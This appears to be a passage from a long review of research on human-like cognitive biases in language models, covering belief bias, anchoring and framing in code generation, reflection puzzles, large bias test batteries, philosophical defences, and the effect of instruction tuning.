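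For most of the problems, the researchers calculated how much the question raised the log probability of each possible answer, log P(answer given the question) − log P(answer given a neutral text), and chose the answer with the largest increase. Without the subtraction, an answer could be chosen just because its wording is common. They did not sample answers from the model.

One of the arguments was that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion does not follow, since the transparent gems might all be of other kinds. Chinchilla accepted around 90% of the arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not they were valid, which was about the same rate as people in a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues. It rejected most of the arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Validity also affected its answers, but much less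 than believability did.

Chinchilla could do the logic when it was instead asked to pick the valid conclusion from a list. It was right 70–80% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and believability made little difference. People are also less biased when they compare arguments than when they judge one alone. The difference between the two formats matters for anyone who uses a model to check reasoning, because a checker usually has to judge a single finished argument.

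On the Wason task, Chinchilla did well with realistic rules, such as one that passengers leaving the United States must have shown a passport. It did no better than chance with arbitrary rules, such as one that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion. People also do better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. When the travel rule was changed to require a driving licence, Chinchilla tended to answer as though it still required a passport. GPT-3 had made a similar error when asked about a bat that cost more than itself, giving the answer to the familiar version of the question. Chinchilla's other errors were less like people's, because people who get the task wrong mostly turn over a card that the rule mentions, and Chinchilla showed no such preference.

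Chinchilla was trained only to predict text, so its belief bias arose without training on human ratings. Dasgupta and colleagues also argued against the view that language models are System 1 and need a separate logical component to supply System 2. After being shown five solved examples with made-up words, Chinchilla was nearly perfect on simple size comparisons, and believability no longer affected its accuracy. The same method reduced the bias on the longer arguments, but much of it remained.

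They also warned that such errors may be especially hard for people to detect, because people share the bias. Someone who already accepts a conclusion has little reason to examine the argument for it, so a person supervising the model could miss the cases that most need supervision.

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), the published successor to this study, compared five models with nearly 1,000 people on the same new problems. Belief swayed the people and all five models when they judged arguments. Even among arguments of the same type, the ones people found hard tended to be hard for the models too, which is better evidence of a resemblance than similar average scores.

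Two other results were less favourable to the parallel between models and people. The larger models generally did better than people on the Wason task. On the size comparisons, Chinchilla had beaten chance in 2022 only when the right answer was believable, but all the models now scored highly whether or not it was. Lampinen and colleagues had revised the format of the questions so that people could answer them too, and the original effect seems to have depended on the old format.

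### Human biases as a guide to programming errors

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) used human biases to guess how models that write computer code would fail. They mainly tested Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. They also tested CodeGen, a smaller model from Salesforce.

The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises. Each exercise gives the first line of a function (a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result) and an English description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and software runs it on test cases. Codex solved 32.9% of the exercises in their original form. For each bias, Jones and Steinhardt added something to the prompt that should not have changed the task, measured how far accuracy fell, and checked whether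 the faulty programs contained the mistake they had predicted.

Jones and Steinhardt tested Codex for a framing effect by using irrelevant code in place of irrelevant wording. They preceded the exercise with the opening of an unrelated function, completed with a single useless line, such as one that prints "Hello world!" or always returns "False". Codex's accuracy fell to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line. The useless line appeared in 81% of the programs Codex wrote, compared with 4.5% before they added it to the prompt.

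To test anchoring, they used code as the anchor rather than a number, placing a flawed solution before the exercise. The flawed solution had the right first line and sometimes the first few lines of a correct answer, but then went wrong, for example by looping through the inputs and printing each one. The exercise itself began with the same correct lines. If Codex adjusted too little from the flawed solution, parts of that solution should appear in the new program. When the prompt included at least one line of the correct answer, the unwanted loop appeared in 32–61% of Codex's programs. Some of these programs worked despite the loop, so Codex did not always copy the whole flawed solution.

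The comparison with framing is loose. Tversky and Kahneman described the same options in two equivalent ways, whereas Jones and Steinhardt added a whole function to the prompt that was irrelevant to the task. A human programmer would probably not copy it. Jones and Steinhardt claimed only to draw inspiration from human biases, and they pointed out that the model may have been predicting well. Unfinished functions may often appear next to each other in files on GitHub. Even so, a likely continuation of the file can be useless to the person who asked for the program.

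Two further tests were closer to their human counterparts. In *attribute substitution*, people answer an easier question in place of the one they were asked. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex to write functions with misleading names, such as one that adds its inputs but is called "product_plus_five". Codex had solved all of these tasks without the names, but it solved fewer than 5% with them. In 52–80% of cases, depending on where the name appeared, it wrote the program that the name described.

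The other test concerned availability. Programmers square numbers and then add them more often than they add numbers and then square the total. When Jones and Steinhardt asked for the less common order in tasks of this kind, accuracy fell from 50% to 17%, and most of the wrong programs followed the more common order. Jones and Steinhardt assumed that this order was also more common in the training data, but did not count how often each appeared.

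Jones and Steinhardt based their safety argument on an experiment about deleting files. They argued that an error rate is not enough to judge a system by, because some errors do far more harm than others. For example, code that deletes the wrong files is worse than code that fails to run, because the harm is hard to undo. Based on attribute substitution, they predicted that Codex would simplify a condition with several parts. They asked it for code to delete only those files that used *all* of several named software packages. With one or two packages, Codex was right 90% of the time. With three or more, at least 80% of the time it wrote code that would wrongly delete files, because the code checked for any one of the packages or only for the first. It checked only for the first more often as the list grew longer.

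Jones and Steinhardt had thus predicted a dangerous failure and found it without waiting for a user to lose files. The method requires no access to a model's inner workings, so testers can apply it to each new system as it comes out. Jones and Steinhardt acknowledged that the method is limited because models may also fail in ways that no human error would suggest.

They also tested GPT-3 for number anchoring, with 14 questions such as how long the Mississippi is. When the prompt contained a figure 50% above or below the truth, GPT-3's estimate moved toward that figure in 43% of cases and away from it in 11%. Most of the remaining answers were gibberish. But the prompt presented the figure as a fact, in the form "the length is greater than 1000". A reader could reasonably take that as a hint that the answer is not far from 1,000, whereas a number from a wheel of fortune gives no such hint.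 This difference might help explain why Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge found no anchoring in GPT-3.

### Errors that grew and then vanished

All of these studies examined one model or a few. A larger comparison began with *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), which found that GPT-3 made the errors of human intuition. The researchers then revised this conclusion because ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided those errors. The final version, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), covers ten OpenAI models, from the original GPT to GPT-4, and 455 people.

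The test had 150 problems modelled on Frederick's three questions, with new objects and numbers. Fifty were price problems like the one about the bat and ball. Fifty were about how long a larger group of machines or workers would take to do proportionally more work. The other fifty were about when something that doubles in size every day had reached half its final size. This table gives the results for people and four of the models.

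| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (curie, a smaller version) | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003, the last before ChatGPT) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Models smaller than curie gave the tempting answer less than 5% of the time, mostly because they gave no sensible answer. The original GPT, for example, once replied "a lot". A model has to understand a question fairly well before the question can mislead it, so the rise in human-like errors partly reflects better comprehension. Even curie's 15% was mostly luck, because it tended to repeat numbers from the question, which happens to solve the problems about machines.

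Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that davinci-003 was far more prone to intuitive answers than people, giving them 80% of the time compared with 55% for people. But they set the temperature to zero. At that setting, even a model that imitated people perfectly would err every time on a problem that most people get wrong, so the setting alone could explain the gap.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, removed the words "more than" from the price problems, and davinci-003 then got all of them right. This does less than it seems to rule out poor arithmetic as the cause of its earlier errors, because without those words the problems call for the plain subtraction the model was already doing. Frederick's banana and bagel problem was a better control because it kept the algebra. Hagendorff and Fabi do show that the errors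 were not limited to OpenAI's models. BLOOM and LLaMA, from other developers, gave intuitive answers 56% and 63% of the time.

Semantic illusions, which are questions that hide a false assumption, provide a check that needs no arithmetic. One is the question about Moses, and another asks where on their bodies whales have their gills. Davinci-003 went along with the false assumption in 72% of 50 such questions, and people did so in 64%. To rule out ignorance, the researchers asked the model separately for the relevant fact and counted an answer as intuitive only if the model knew it. Davinci-003 spotted the false assumption 18% of the time, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 74% and GPT-4 88%.

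The obvious explanation for the improvement was that the ChatGPT models wrote out their reasoning, which they did unprompted for most of the reflection problems. Writing out reasoning does help. When the researchers told davinci-003 to use algebra, its correct answers rose from 5% to 28% and its intuitive ones fell from 80% to 29%, although it made new kinds of errors in many of its calculations.

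But when they told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it, accuracy changed little. The GPT-3.5 version did about as well as before. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and it gave the tempting answer 10% of the time, up from none. Whatever changed after davinci-003 therefore affected the answers the models gave without first writing out their reasoning.

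Hagendorff and colleagues described this as better intuition. Similarly, people who solve the bat-and-ball problem often have the right answer within seconds. But this description does not explain how the intuition improved.

The models may have seen many such puzzles in training. Changing the objects and numbers prevents a model from repeating a remembered answer, but it can still apply a remembered formula. In the price problems, the answer is always half of what remains after subtracting the difference from the total. In the doubling problems, it is the total time minus one unit, and in the machine problems, it is usually the time already given. Davinci-003 learned these patterns from solved examples in the prompt. Two examples raised its accuracy on the machine problems from 2% to 92%, and seven raised its accuracy on the doubling problems from 12% to 92%. On the price problems, it took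 thirty examples to go from zero to 78%. Memory explains the results on the semantic illusions less well, because those questions share no formula.

The third possible explanation is tuning. OpenAI says it made the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT by tuning davinci-003 for conversation. The two models are probably about the same size, so a larger network does not explain the jump between them. Davinci-003 had already gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the use of human ratings alone does not explain it either. OpenAI changed the procedure for ChatGPT, with trainers playing both the user and the assistant, but it published too little for outsiders to test whether this mattered. Tuning could also explain the semantic illusions. If trainers reward a model for pointing out false assumptions, it may learn to do so out of habit, without its judgement improving in general.

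### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bard on the classic problems

The new models could solve reflection problems but still showed some biases. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave classic problems to ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and to Google's chatbot Bard in March 2023, and repeated them in August with GPT-4 added. In the disease problem, all three models preferred one programme when the question was worded in terms of lives saved and the other when it was worded in terms of deaths, though Bard had become consistent by August. All three also said that a shy, withdrawn man was most likely a librarian.

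The three models showed no number anchoring. When asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below 95, none seemed to use the 95, but none answered properly either. Bard gave the figure as 54%, apparently because Africa has 54 countries. On the hospital problem, GPT-4 was right, while the other two wrongly chose the large hospital. Their error was not the typical human one, which is to say that the hospitals are equal.

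These were demonstrations rather than full experiments, and they used about one prompt for each bias. The results were also unstable. In March, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 correctly calculated the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, but in August it got the answer wrong. Bard did the reverse.

More seriously, Talboy and Fuller began each session by telling the model to imagine that it was a human without reference materials. A model that followed this instruction well might make human errors on purpose. Their standard for the librarian question is also doubtful. They held that all the listed jobs were equally likely, but some jobs are more common than others, and a description of someone's character is at least some evidence of their job.

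Their practical warning applies regardless of these details. The models backed up their answers, including wrong ones, with long, fluent explanations, which Talboy and Fuller said create an "illusion of authority". ChatGPT even responded that it had no personal beliefs, biases or emotions that could influence its reasoning as a human's do. Talboy and Fuller also opposed Fabi and Hagendorff's earlier suggestion that designers deliberately build some human biases into algorithms to speed up their decisions. They argued that in medicine, ignoring how rare a disease is can lead to harmful treatment.

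### One subject or many?

Binz and Schulz asked whether a language model should count as one participant in an experiment or as many, since it is a single system trained on the writing of many people. If a model is like many participants, an experimenter should sample it many times and compare the spread of its answers with the spread among people, but if it is like one, a single fixed answer may be enough. Much of the early work used fixed answers from the model but compared them with percentages of people, which mixes the two approaches.

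It was also unclear how much of the resemblance came from the way models process a problem and how much from human answers in the training text. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) raised this question in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, a reply to Binz and Schulz, and argued that tests should look beyond human biases. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* later gave them some support, reporting that most of the models' wrong answers were not typical human errors. GPT-3.5 had the highest share of human-like errors, but made them in only 21.7% of cases.

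No one knew either whether the improvement on reflection problems would extend to other biases, or how reasoning models, which did not yet exist, would perform. Training can reward the one correct answer to a reflection problem, but the disease problem has no correct answer. Either programme is a reasonable choice, and the bias appears only when someone compares answers to the two versions. A developer could therefore reward correct answers to every puzzle without changing a framing effect, and GPT-4 still showed one in August 2023. Later models have been similarly uneven. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with people in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models did better than people on a Wason-type task in nearly every condition, but they still showed availability effects when they judged how common words were.

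## Larger test batteries and the dispute over what they measure, 2023 to 2026

Most early tests used only a few prompts per bias, so a small change of wording could reverse the result. From 2023 onward, researchers built larger test batteries, using software to generate thousands of prompts from templates. They found signs of human biases in nearly every model they tested. Critics replied that many of the supposedly biased answers were reasonable, and that models had memorized some of the correct ones.

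### How researchers score a bias

One answer is rarely enough to reveal a bias. If a model advises a manager to spend 70% of a budget on advertising, nobody can say that 70% is wrong. Experimenters therefore write two prompts that differ only in the feature that might cause the bias. The treatment prompt includes the feature and the control prompt leaves it out. The model answers both on the same numbered scale, over many scenarios or repeated runs, and the bias score is

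s = k × (treatment mean − control mean) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of points on the scale, and the experimenter sets k to +1 or −1 so that a positive score means a shift in the direction that people show. The largest possible shift is n − 1 steps, so the score always lies between −1 and +1.

Suppose the budget options run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, numbered 1 to 11. The model's average choice is option 5 in the control prompt and option 7 when the prompt first mentions a high percentage. People's estimates also rise after a high number, so k is +1 and the score is (7 − 5)/10 = +0.2. People's estimates fall after a low number, so k is −1, and a drop from 5 to 3 also scores +0.2. A score near zero can mean that the model's choices did not shift, or that shifts in opposite directions cancelled out.

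### Two large batteries

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for the 30 biases that management research mentions most often. They wrote a control template and a treatment template for each bias, and OpenAI's GPT-4o filled in the details to fit 200 invented business decisions. With five versions of each pairing of bias and decision, this made 30,000 tests. For anchoring, the control prompt asked what share of a resource to allocate to some purpose. The treatment prompt first asked whether the manager intended to allocate more than a percentage the software had picked arbitrarily, such as 87%.

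Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models, and most of the average scores were positive. The framing effect averaged 0.41 and anchoring 0.39. Only two biases averaged strongly in the opposite direction from humans, including status quo bias. A single model's scores could vary widely across biases. GPT-4o scored 0.60 on anchoring, 0.12 on escalation of commitment (similar to the sunk-cost effect), and 0.00 on confirmation bias.

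Malberg and colleagues divided each shift by the larger of the two answers instead of by n − 1, so these scores are not on the scale described above. A two-step shift from 5 to 7 scores 2/7, or about 0.29, while a two-step shift from 1 to 3 scores 2/3, or about 0.67. A bias can therefore look larger just because the control answers were low.

Malberg and colleagues ranked the models by averaging the absolute values of their scores. The models ranged from 0.32 to 0.41, while a program that picked answers at random got 0.54, although its signed scores averaged about zero. The ranking thus counts inconsistency as bias, which may be one reason they found no clear relation between a model's size or ability and how biased it was.

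Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million responses. They wrote 220 scenarios with the help of psychologists, used software to vary the names and numbers, and presented each scenario at five levels of detail. They measured bias by counting the answers that matched it, not by comparing pairs of prompts. These answers made up 17.8% of the total for OpenAI's o4-mini and 57.3% for the smallest model, a half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. Larger models gave fewer biased answers, though most of the improvement came below 32 billion parameters. Longer prompts reduced most of the biases but made models more likely to attribute a person's behaviour to character instead of circumstances.

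These percentages are hard to interpret without a control prompt. A model that guesses between two options will pick the biased one about half the time, so the smallest model's 57% may mostly reflect guessing. In some example questions, the answer counted as biased is also defensible. One offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, but a person can prefer the certain 100 without being inconsistent.

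In another question, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist, and one wears overalls while the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues regard the two as equally likely to be the therapist, but clothes are evidence of occupation. If half of electricians wear overalls and only 2% of therapists do, the odds are 49 to 1 that the person in dress trousers is the therapist. The question belongs to the representativeness category, where the models did worst, with 49% to 60% of answers counted as biased, depending on the level of detail. Some of those answers may have been reasonable.

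Neither group gave its prompts to people, so the results can show whether a model is biased in the same direction as people but not whether it is more biased. The two studies also differ on whether larger models are less biased. One way to reconcile them is to separate questions that have a correct answer from those that don't.

### Better at probability, more human about preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, separated questions about beliefs from questions about preferences. They judged beliefs by Bayes' rule and preferences by expected utility theory, on which a consistent person gives every possible final outcome a value and picks the option with the highest average value. They tested twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, using an older model and a large and a small version of a newer one from each company.

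One of the preference questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky. A person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of winning another $1,000 or nothing. In the second version, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer a total of $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second, and no consistent set of values for the final amounts can justify the switch.

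On the ten belief questions, newer and larger models did better. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. Of the four large newer models, all but Meta's gave mostly rational answers to these questions. On the six preference questions, newer and larger models instead gave the typical human answer more often. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave it on four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three and the older Claude 2 on one.

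Bini and colleagues found the same split in two tasks closer to real finance. In one, models were given a series of numbers and forecast the next ones. The series followed the rule xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ, in which ρ is the share of each value that carries over to the next and ε is random noise. People tend to overestimate ρ, so they expect an unusually high value to last longer than it will. The small newer models made this error, while the large ones came close to the true ρ. In the other task, models looked at charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. Here the large models behaved more like people, because their investments depended more on how visually striking the chart was.

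These differences often depend on one or two questions, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. But other evidence supports the result on beliefs. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) tested OpenAI's models on a task that requires inferring which bingo cage a sample of balls came from. GPT-3.5 did worse than people, GPT-4 about as well and GPT-4o better. Rewriting the problem to be about ponds did not significantly change their accuracy, so they had not simply memorized the wording.

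The split also makes sense given how developers train models, because the $1,000 problem, like the disease problem, has no correct answer to reward. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory made its answers only modestly more rational.

### A philosopher's defence of the models

In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that many of the errors researchers attribute to models are not biases. Psychologists such as Gigerenzer have long defended people against the same charge, and Thorstad thinks their defences work at least as well for models. In a fuller version of the argument, *Cognitive bias in large language models*, he defines a bias as a violation of a genuine norm, and counts something as a bias in a model only if it would be one in a person. He applies this standard to three cases.

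On the Wason task, Thorstad's defence relies on work by the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater. In his version, the cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and the rule is that an ace has a two on the other side. The logical choice is to turn the ace and the seven, but people usually turn the ace and the two. Oaksford and Chater suggested that people want to find out whether aces and twos go together at all, so they turn the cards that best distinguish a world where every ace has a two behind it from one where aces and twos are unrelated.

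Whether this justifies the human choice depends on how common aces and twos are. Suppose the two worlds start out equally likely, one card in ten has an ace, and a card without an ace has a one-in-ten chance of having a two. The information from a card can be measured in bits, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes–no question. On average the ace provides 0.76 bits, the two 0.16, the seven 0.05 and the king none, so the usual human choice is the best one. If both chances are one in two, the two provides only 0.02 bits and the seven 0.31, so the logical choice is the best one. Wason's original rule was about even numbers, which are not rare, so the defence has to assume that people carry over a habit from everyday life, where most things that rules mention are uncommon.

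The defence is weaker for models. When Binz and Schulz changed the order of the cards, GPT-3 turned the equivalents of the ace and the king, and the king is useless on either reading of the task. Thorstad also relies on Chinchilla, which he says tended to turn the equivalent of the 2. But Dasgupta and colleagues reported that Chinchilla's errors did not favour the cards that the rule mentions. Human errors do favour those cards, and this is the pattern that Oaksford and Chater set out to explain.

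Thorstad defends belief bias in a similar way. If good reasoning should lead to probable conclusions, it makes sense to trust an argument more when its conclusion is already likely. That is reasonable for someone deciding what to believe, but less helpful in a model that checks arguments for someone else. The user already has an opinion about the conclusion, and will count it twice if the model's verdict on the argument includes the same opinion. Thorstad points out that Chinchilla gave more logical answers after a little instruction, so it could do the task. Users who don't know to give this instruction will still get the biased answers.

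The defence is much stronger for drug interactions. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories. About 85% of the training examples belonged to one category, "no interaction". Lin and Ng then replaced the medical terms in the descriptions with "N/A". They argued that an unbiased model should now choose each category 20% of the time, and they counted any departure as availability bias. After the full training, the model chose "no interaction" 72% of the time, which gave a score of 52 points for that category.

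Thorstad replies that a model with no other information should use what it has learned about how common each category is. This seems right, and Tversky and Kahneman's subjects correctly did the same with the engineers and lawyers when they had no sketch to read. The 20% standard is also arbitrary, because merging the four kinds of interaction into one category would raise it to 50%. If anything, the model used the proportions too little, since 72% is below 85%.

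The trend with more training is harder to defend, because a good reasoner's answers should not vary so much. The model chose "no interaction" about 46% of the time after 10 examples, 98% after 100 and 60% after 1,000. But this variation looks more like unstable training than a human bias.

The last case is the experiment in which Jones and Steinhardt placed a flawed solution before a programming exercise and found parts of it in Codex's answer. Thorstad objects that anchoring bias requires misuse of the anchor. House buyers reasonably offer more when the asking price is higher, because asking prices carry information about what houses are worth. The flawed solution likewise resembled a correct one and often began with correct lines. Even if it had been irrelevant, Codex had learned from code written by people who were not trying to mislead anyone, so it was reasonable for Codex to treat what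 came before the exercise as useful.

Codex's accuracy fell even though the exercise still included a full description of the task. This does not prove that Codex gave the flawed code too much weight, because even an ideal reasoner does worse when someone deliberately misleads it in a way it has no reason to expect. Thorstad is right that Jones and Steinhardt did not demonstrate misuse, but his defence only holds where prompts are usually honest and relevant.

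In medicine, for example, a prompt may include a colleague's mistaken first impression. The Radiological Society of North America's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a test in which models answered 84.8% of text-only radiology questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 80.4% with a misleading anchor in the prompt and to 63.7% with a misleading appeal to authority. Trusting the prompt may be sensible on average, but it doesn't help a patient whose notes contain the mistake. Trusting the prompt may also have been sensible in the anchoring test by Malberg and colleagues. Their software picked the percentage arbitrarily, but the prompt didn't indicate that, and a question about spending more than 87% ordinarily suggests that someone is considering spending about that much.

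In 2024 Thorstad conceded that the framing effect Talboy and Fuller found in the disease problem was real and undesirable. The two versions of the problem describe the same programmes, so prior knowledge cannot easily justify different choices. A defender could still argue that "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200. The later version of Thorstad's paper omits the disease problem and lists framing effects among the biases that still need assessment. The average of 0.41 that Malberg and colleagues found across 20 models supports his concession better than Talboy and Fuller's few prompts do.

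### Famous puzzles in disguise

Correct answers can also mislead, because the model may have memorized them, and some models now make no mistakes on the best-known questions. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked a decision model called Jev nine reflection questions 500 times each, and Jev answered correctly all 4,500 times. Three of the questions were Frederick's, three were verbal puzzles from a later test, and three were adaptations of those.

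Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tried to separate memory from reasoning. They tested eight recent models, each with and without written-out reasoning, on 50 standard probability exercises from a university textbook and 20 problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer. The average accuracy was 96% on the textbook exercises and 59% on the tempting problems, where the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, got 84%. That comparison alone doesn't prove that the tempting answers caused the errors, because the 20 problems may have been harder in other ways.

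Avena and colleagues made a more informative comparison by rewriting classic paradoxes with new stories but the same mathematics. The models were almost perfect on all but one of the originals, but their average accuracy fell by more than 20% on the rewritten versions. Some of the stronger models still recognized the original puzzles, so the true effect of memorization may be larger.

The harm from memory was most visible in a changed version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch. In the changed version, the doors hide two sheep and a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep because its billionaire owner will pay to have it back. The host can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the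 host opens one of the other two that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

The contestant should now stay. If the chosen door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host would have revealed the ordinary sheep only half the time. If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed it. The chosen door is therefore twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car, so it hides the valuable sheep with probability 2/3. Several models answered "switch", which is the correct answer to the famous version. Chinchilla had made the same kind of error with the rule about driving licences.

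An error like this is hard to classify. A person who knows the Monty Hall problem well might also say "switch" without thinking, but a person who had never heard of it would have no such habit. A test battery that uses famous problems can therefore make a model look more or less rational than it would be on new ones.

Avena and colleagues also added misleading hints to the tempting problems. A wrong number presented as the user's opinion lowered accuracy by 11%, and a wrong number with an invented argument lowered it by 7%. A wrong answer that another model had actually given, along with its explanation, lowered accuracy by 34%. Every model was susceptible. Here too, trusting the prompt would usually be sensible.

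### Conjunctions, existing policies and the wording of questions

Results on the conjunction fallacy have changed as models have improved. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), ChatGPT (using GPT-3.5) and 20 people read about a woman and judged whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT chose the artist who likes to read in 18 of 20 trials, as did 10 of the 20 people.

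Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared GPT-5's probability judgements with a large set of human ones. They looked for the conjunction fallacy and two related errors: judging "A or B" less probable than "A" alone, and giving a statement and its opposite probabilities that do not add up to 1. They concluded that GPT-5 was more coherent than people without special training.

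GPT-5 was probably not perfectly coherent, though. Imannezhad and colleagues found that its answers fitted early "quantum" models of judgement, which use mathematics from physics to describe how one question affects the next. Those models allow conjunction fallacies but require the probabilities of a statement and its opposite to add up to 1. The fit suggests that GPT-5 still committed some conjunction fallacies, but without the random scatter that makes people's answers inconsistent in other ways.

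The evidence on status quo bias is less clear. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo asked six chatbots about policy dilemmas. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, if pausing would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The researchers used 24 such scenarios, set the size of the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and described the policy either as new or as already in place.

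The chatbots recommended going ahead with a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% when it was new. Wynes and colleagues estimated that the odds of this recommendation were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. The overall percentages imply a ratio of about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably allows for differences between scenarios. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models showed the same pattern. But advice about recipes and home heating showed no clear preference for the status quo, and Malberg and colleagues had found that models tended to prefer change in business decisions.

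Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because someone once judged them worthwhile and repealing them takes effort. But the prompts stated the trade-off exactly, so a policy's existence provided less additional information about its merits. These reasons seem too weak to justify doubling the rate of approval.

The wording of the question is another possible explanation. In the example about turbines, a chatbot that always said "no" would reject the new pause and also refuse to repeal the old one, which would look like a preference for the status quo. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a related problem in moral dilemmas, where models' advice, unlike people's, depended on whether "yes" or "no" stood for a given action. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Wynes and colleagues used two phrasings of each scenario,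 which may or may not have balanced out a general tendency to favour one word.

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, measured such effects of wording in law, medicine, finance and robotics. They kept the facts of each case fixed and changed the question. For example, a model reads about someone who wants to take a retail chain to small claims court. It may answer "yes" both to "Is this a courts question?" and to "This is not a courts question, correct?" Kim and colleagues wrote 54,756 questions about 756 cases and gave them to nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Models that were usually right on single questions were almost never right on every version of the question for the same case.

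This definition of framing is broader than Tversky and Kahneman's. Some versions of the questions stress one part of the evidence or name a wrong answer, and some use negatives, which can confuse people too. The scoring is also strict. Each case in the yes–no format has at least 54 versions, and a model that got each one right 95% of the time, with random errors, would get all 54 right in about 6% of cases. A near-zero score can therefore come from occasional slips as well as from a systematic tendency to give the answer the question suggests. Such slips are common. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* found that a single model's answers to the same task varied significantly between runs, even when the wording stayed the same.

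## Tracing the biases to pretraining, instruction tuning and human feedback

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base and tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's T5 and Mistral 7B to test whether biases come from pretraining or later training.

They tested belief bias and two biases of choice. In the *decoy effect*, adding an option that nobody should want changes which of the other options people prefer. A shopper choosing between a cheap phone and a better, more expensive one may lean toward the second once the shop adds a third that costs more than the second and isn't as good. The *certainty effect* is an extra preference for outcomes that are certain. Most people take $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000, but they tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with every probability divided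 by four, so under expected utility theory a person should choose the same way both times.

For the two choice biases, the bias score was the share of answers that fit the human bias when the biasing feature was present, minus the share when it was absent. For belief bias, the researchers compared arguments about familiar things with arguments of the same form about made-up things such as "zint" and "thade". The score was how much more often a model judged an argument correctly when common knowledge pointed to the right verdict.

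| | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci, base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| davinci-002 (instruction tuning) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| davinci-003 (instruction tuning and RLHF) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 (instruction tuning) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
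| Mistral-Instruct (instruction tuning) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model scored higher than its base model on all three measures, although the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. Google tuned Flan-T5 on example tasks with answers, without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so these biases can grow without human ratings. Human ratings may have strengthened the biases in davinci-003, but OpenAI published too little about the model to rule out other causes.

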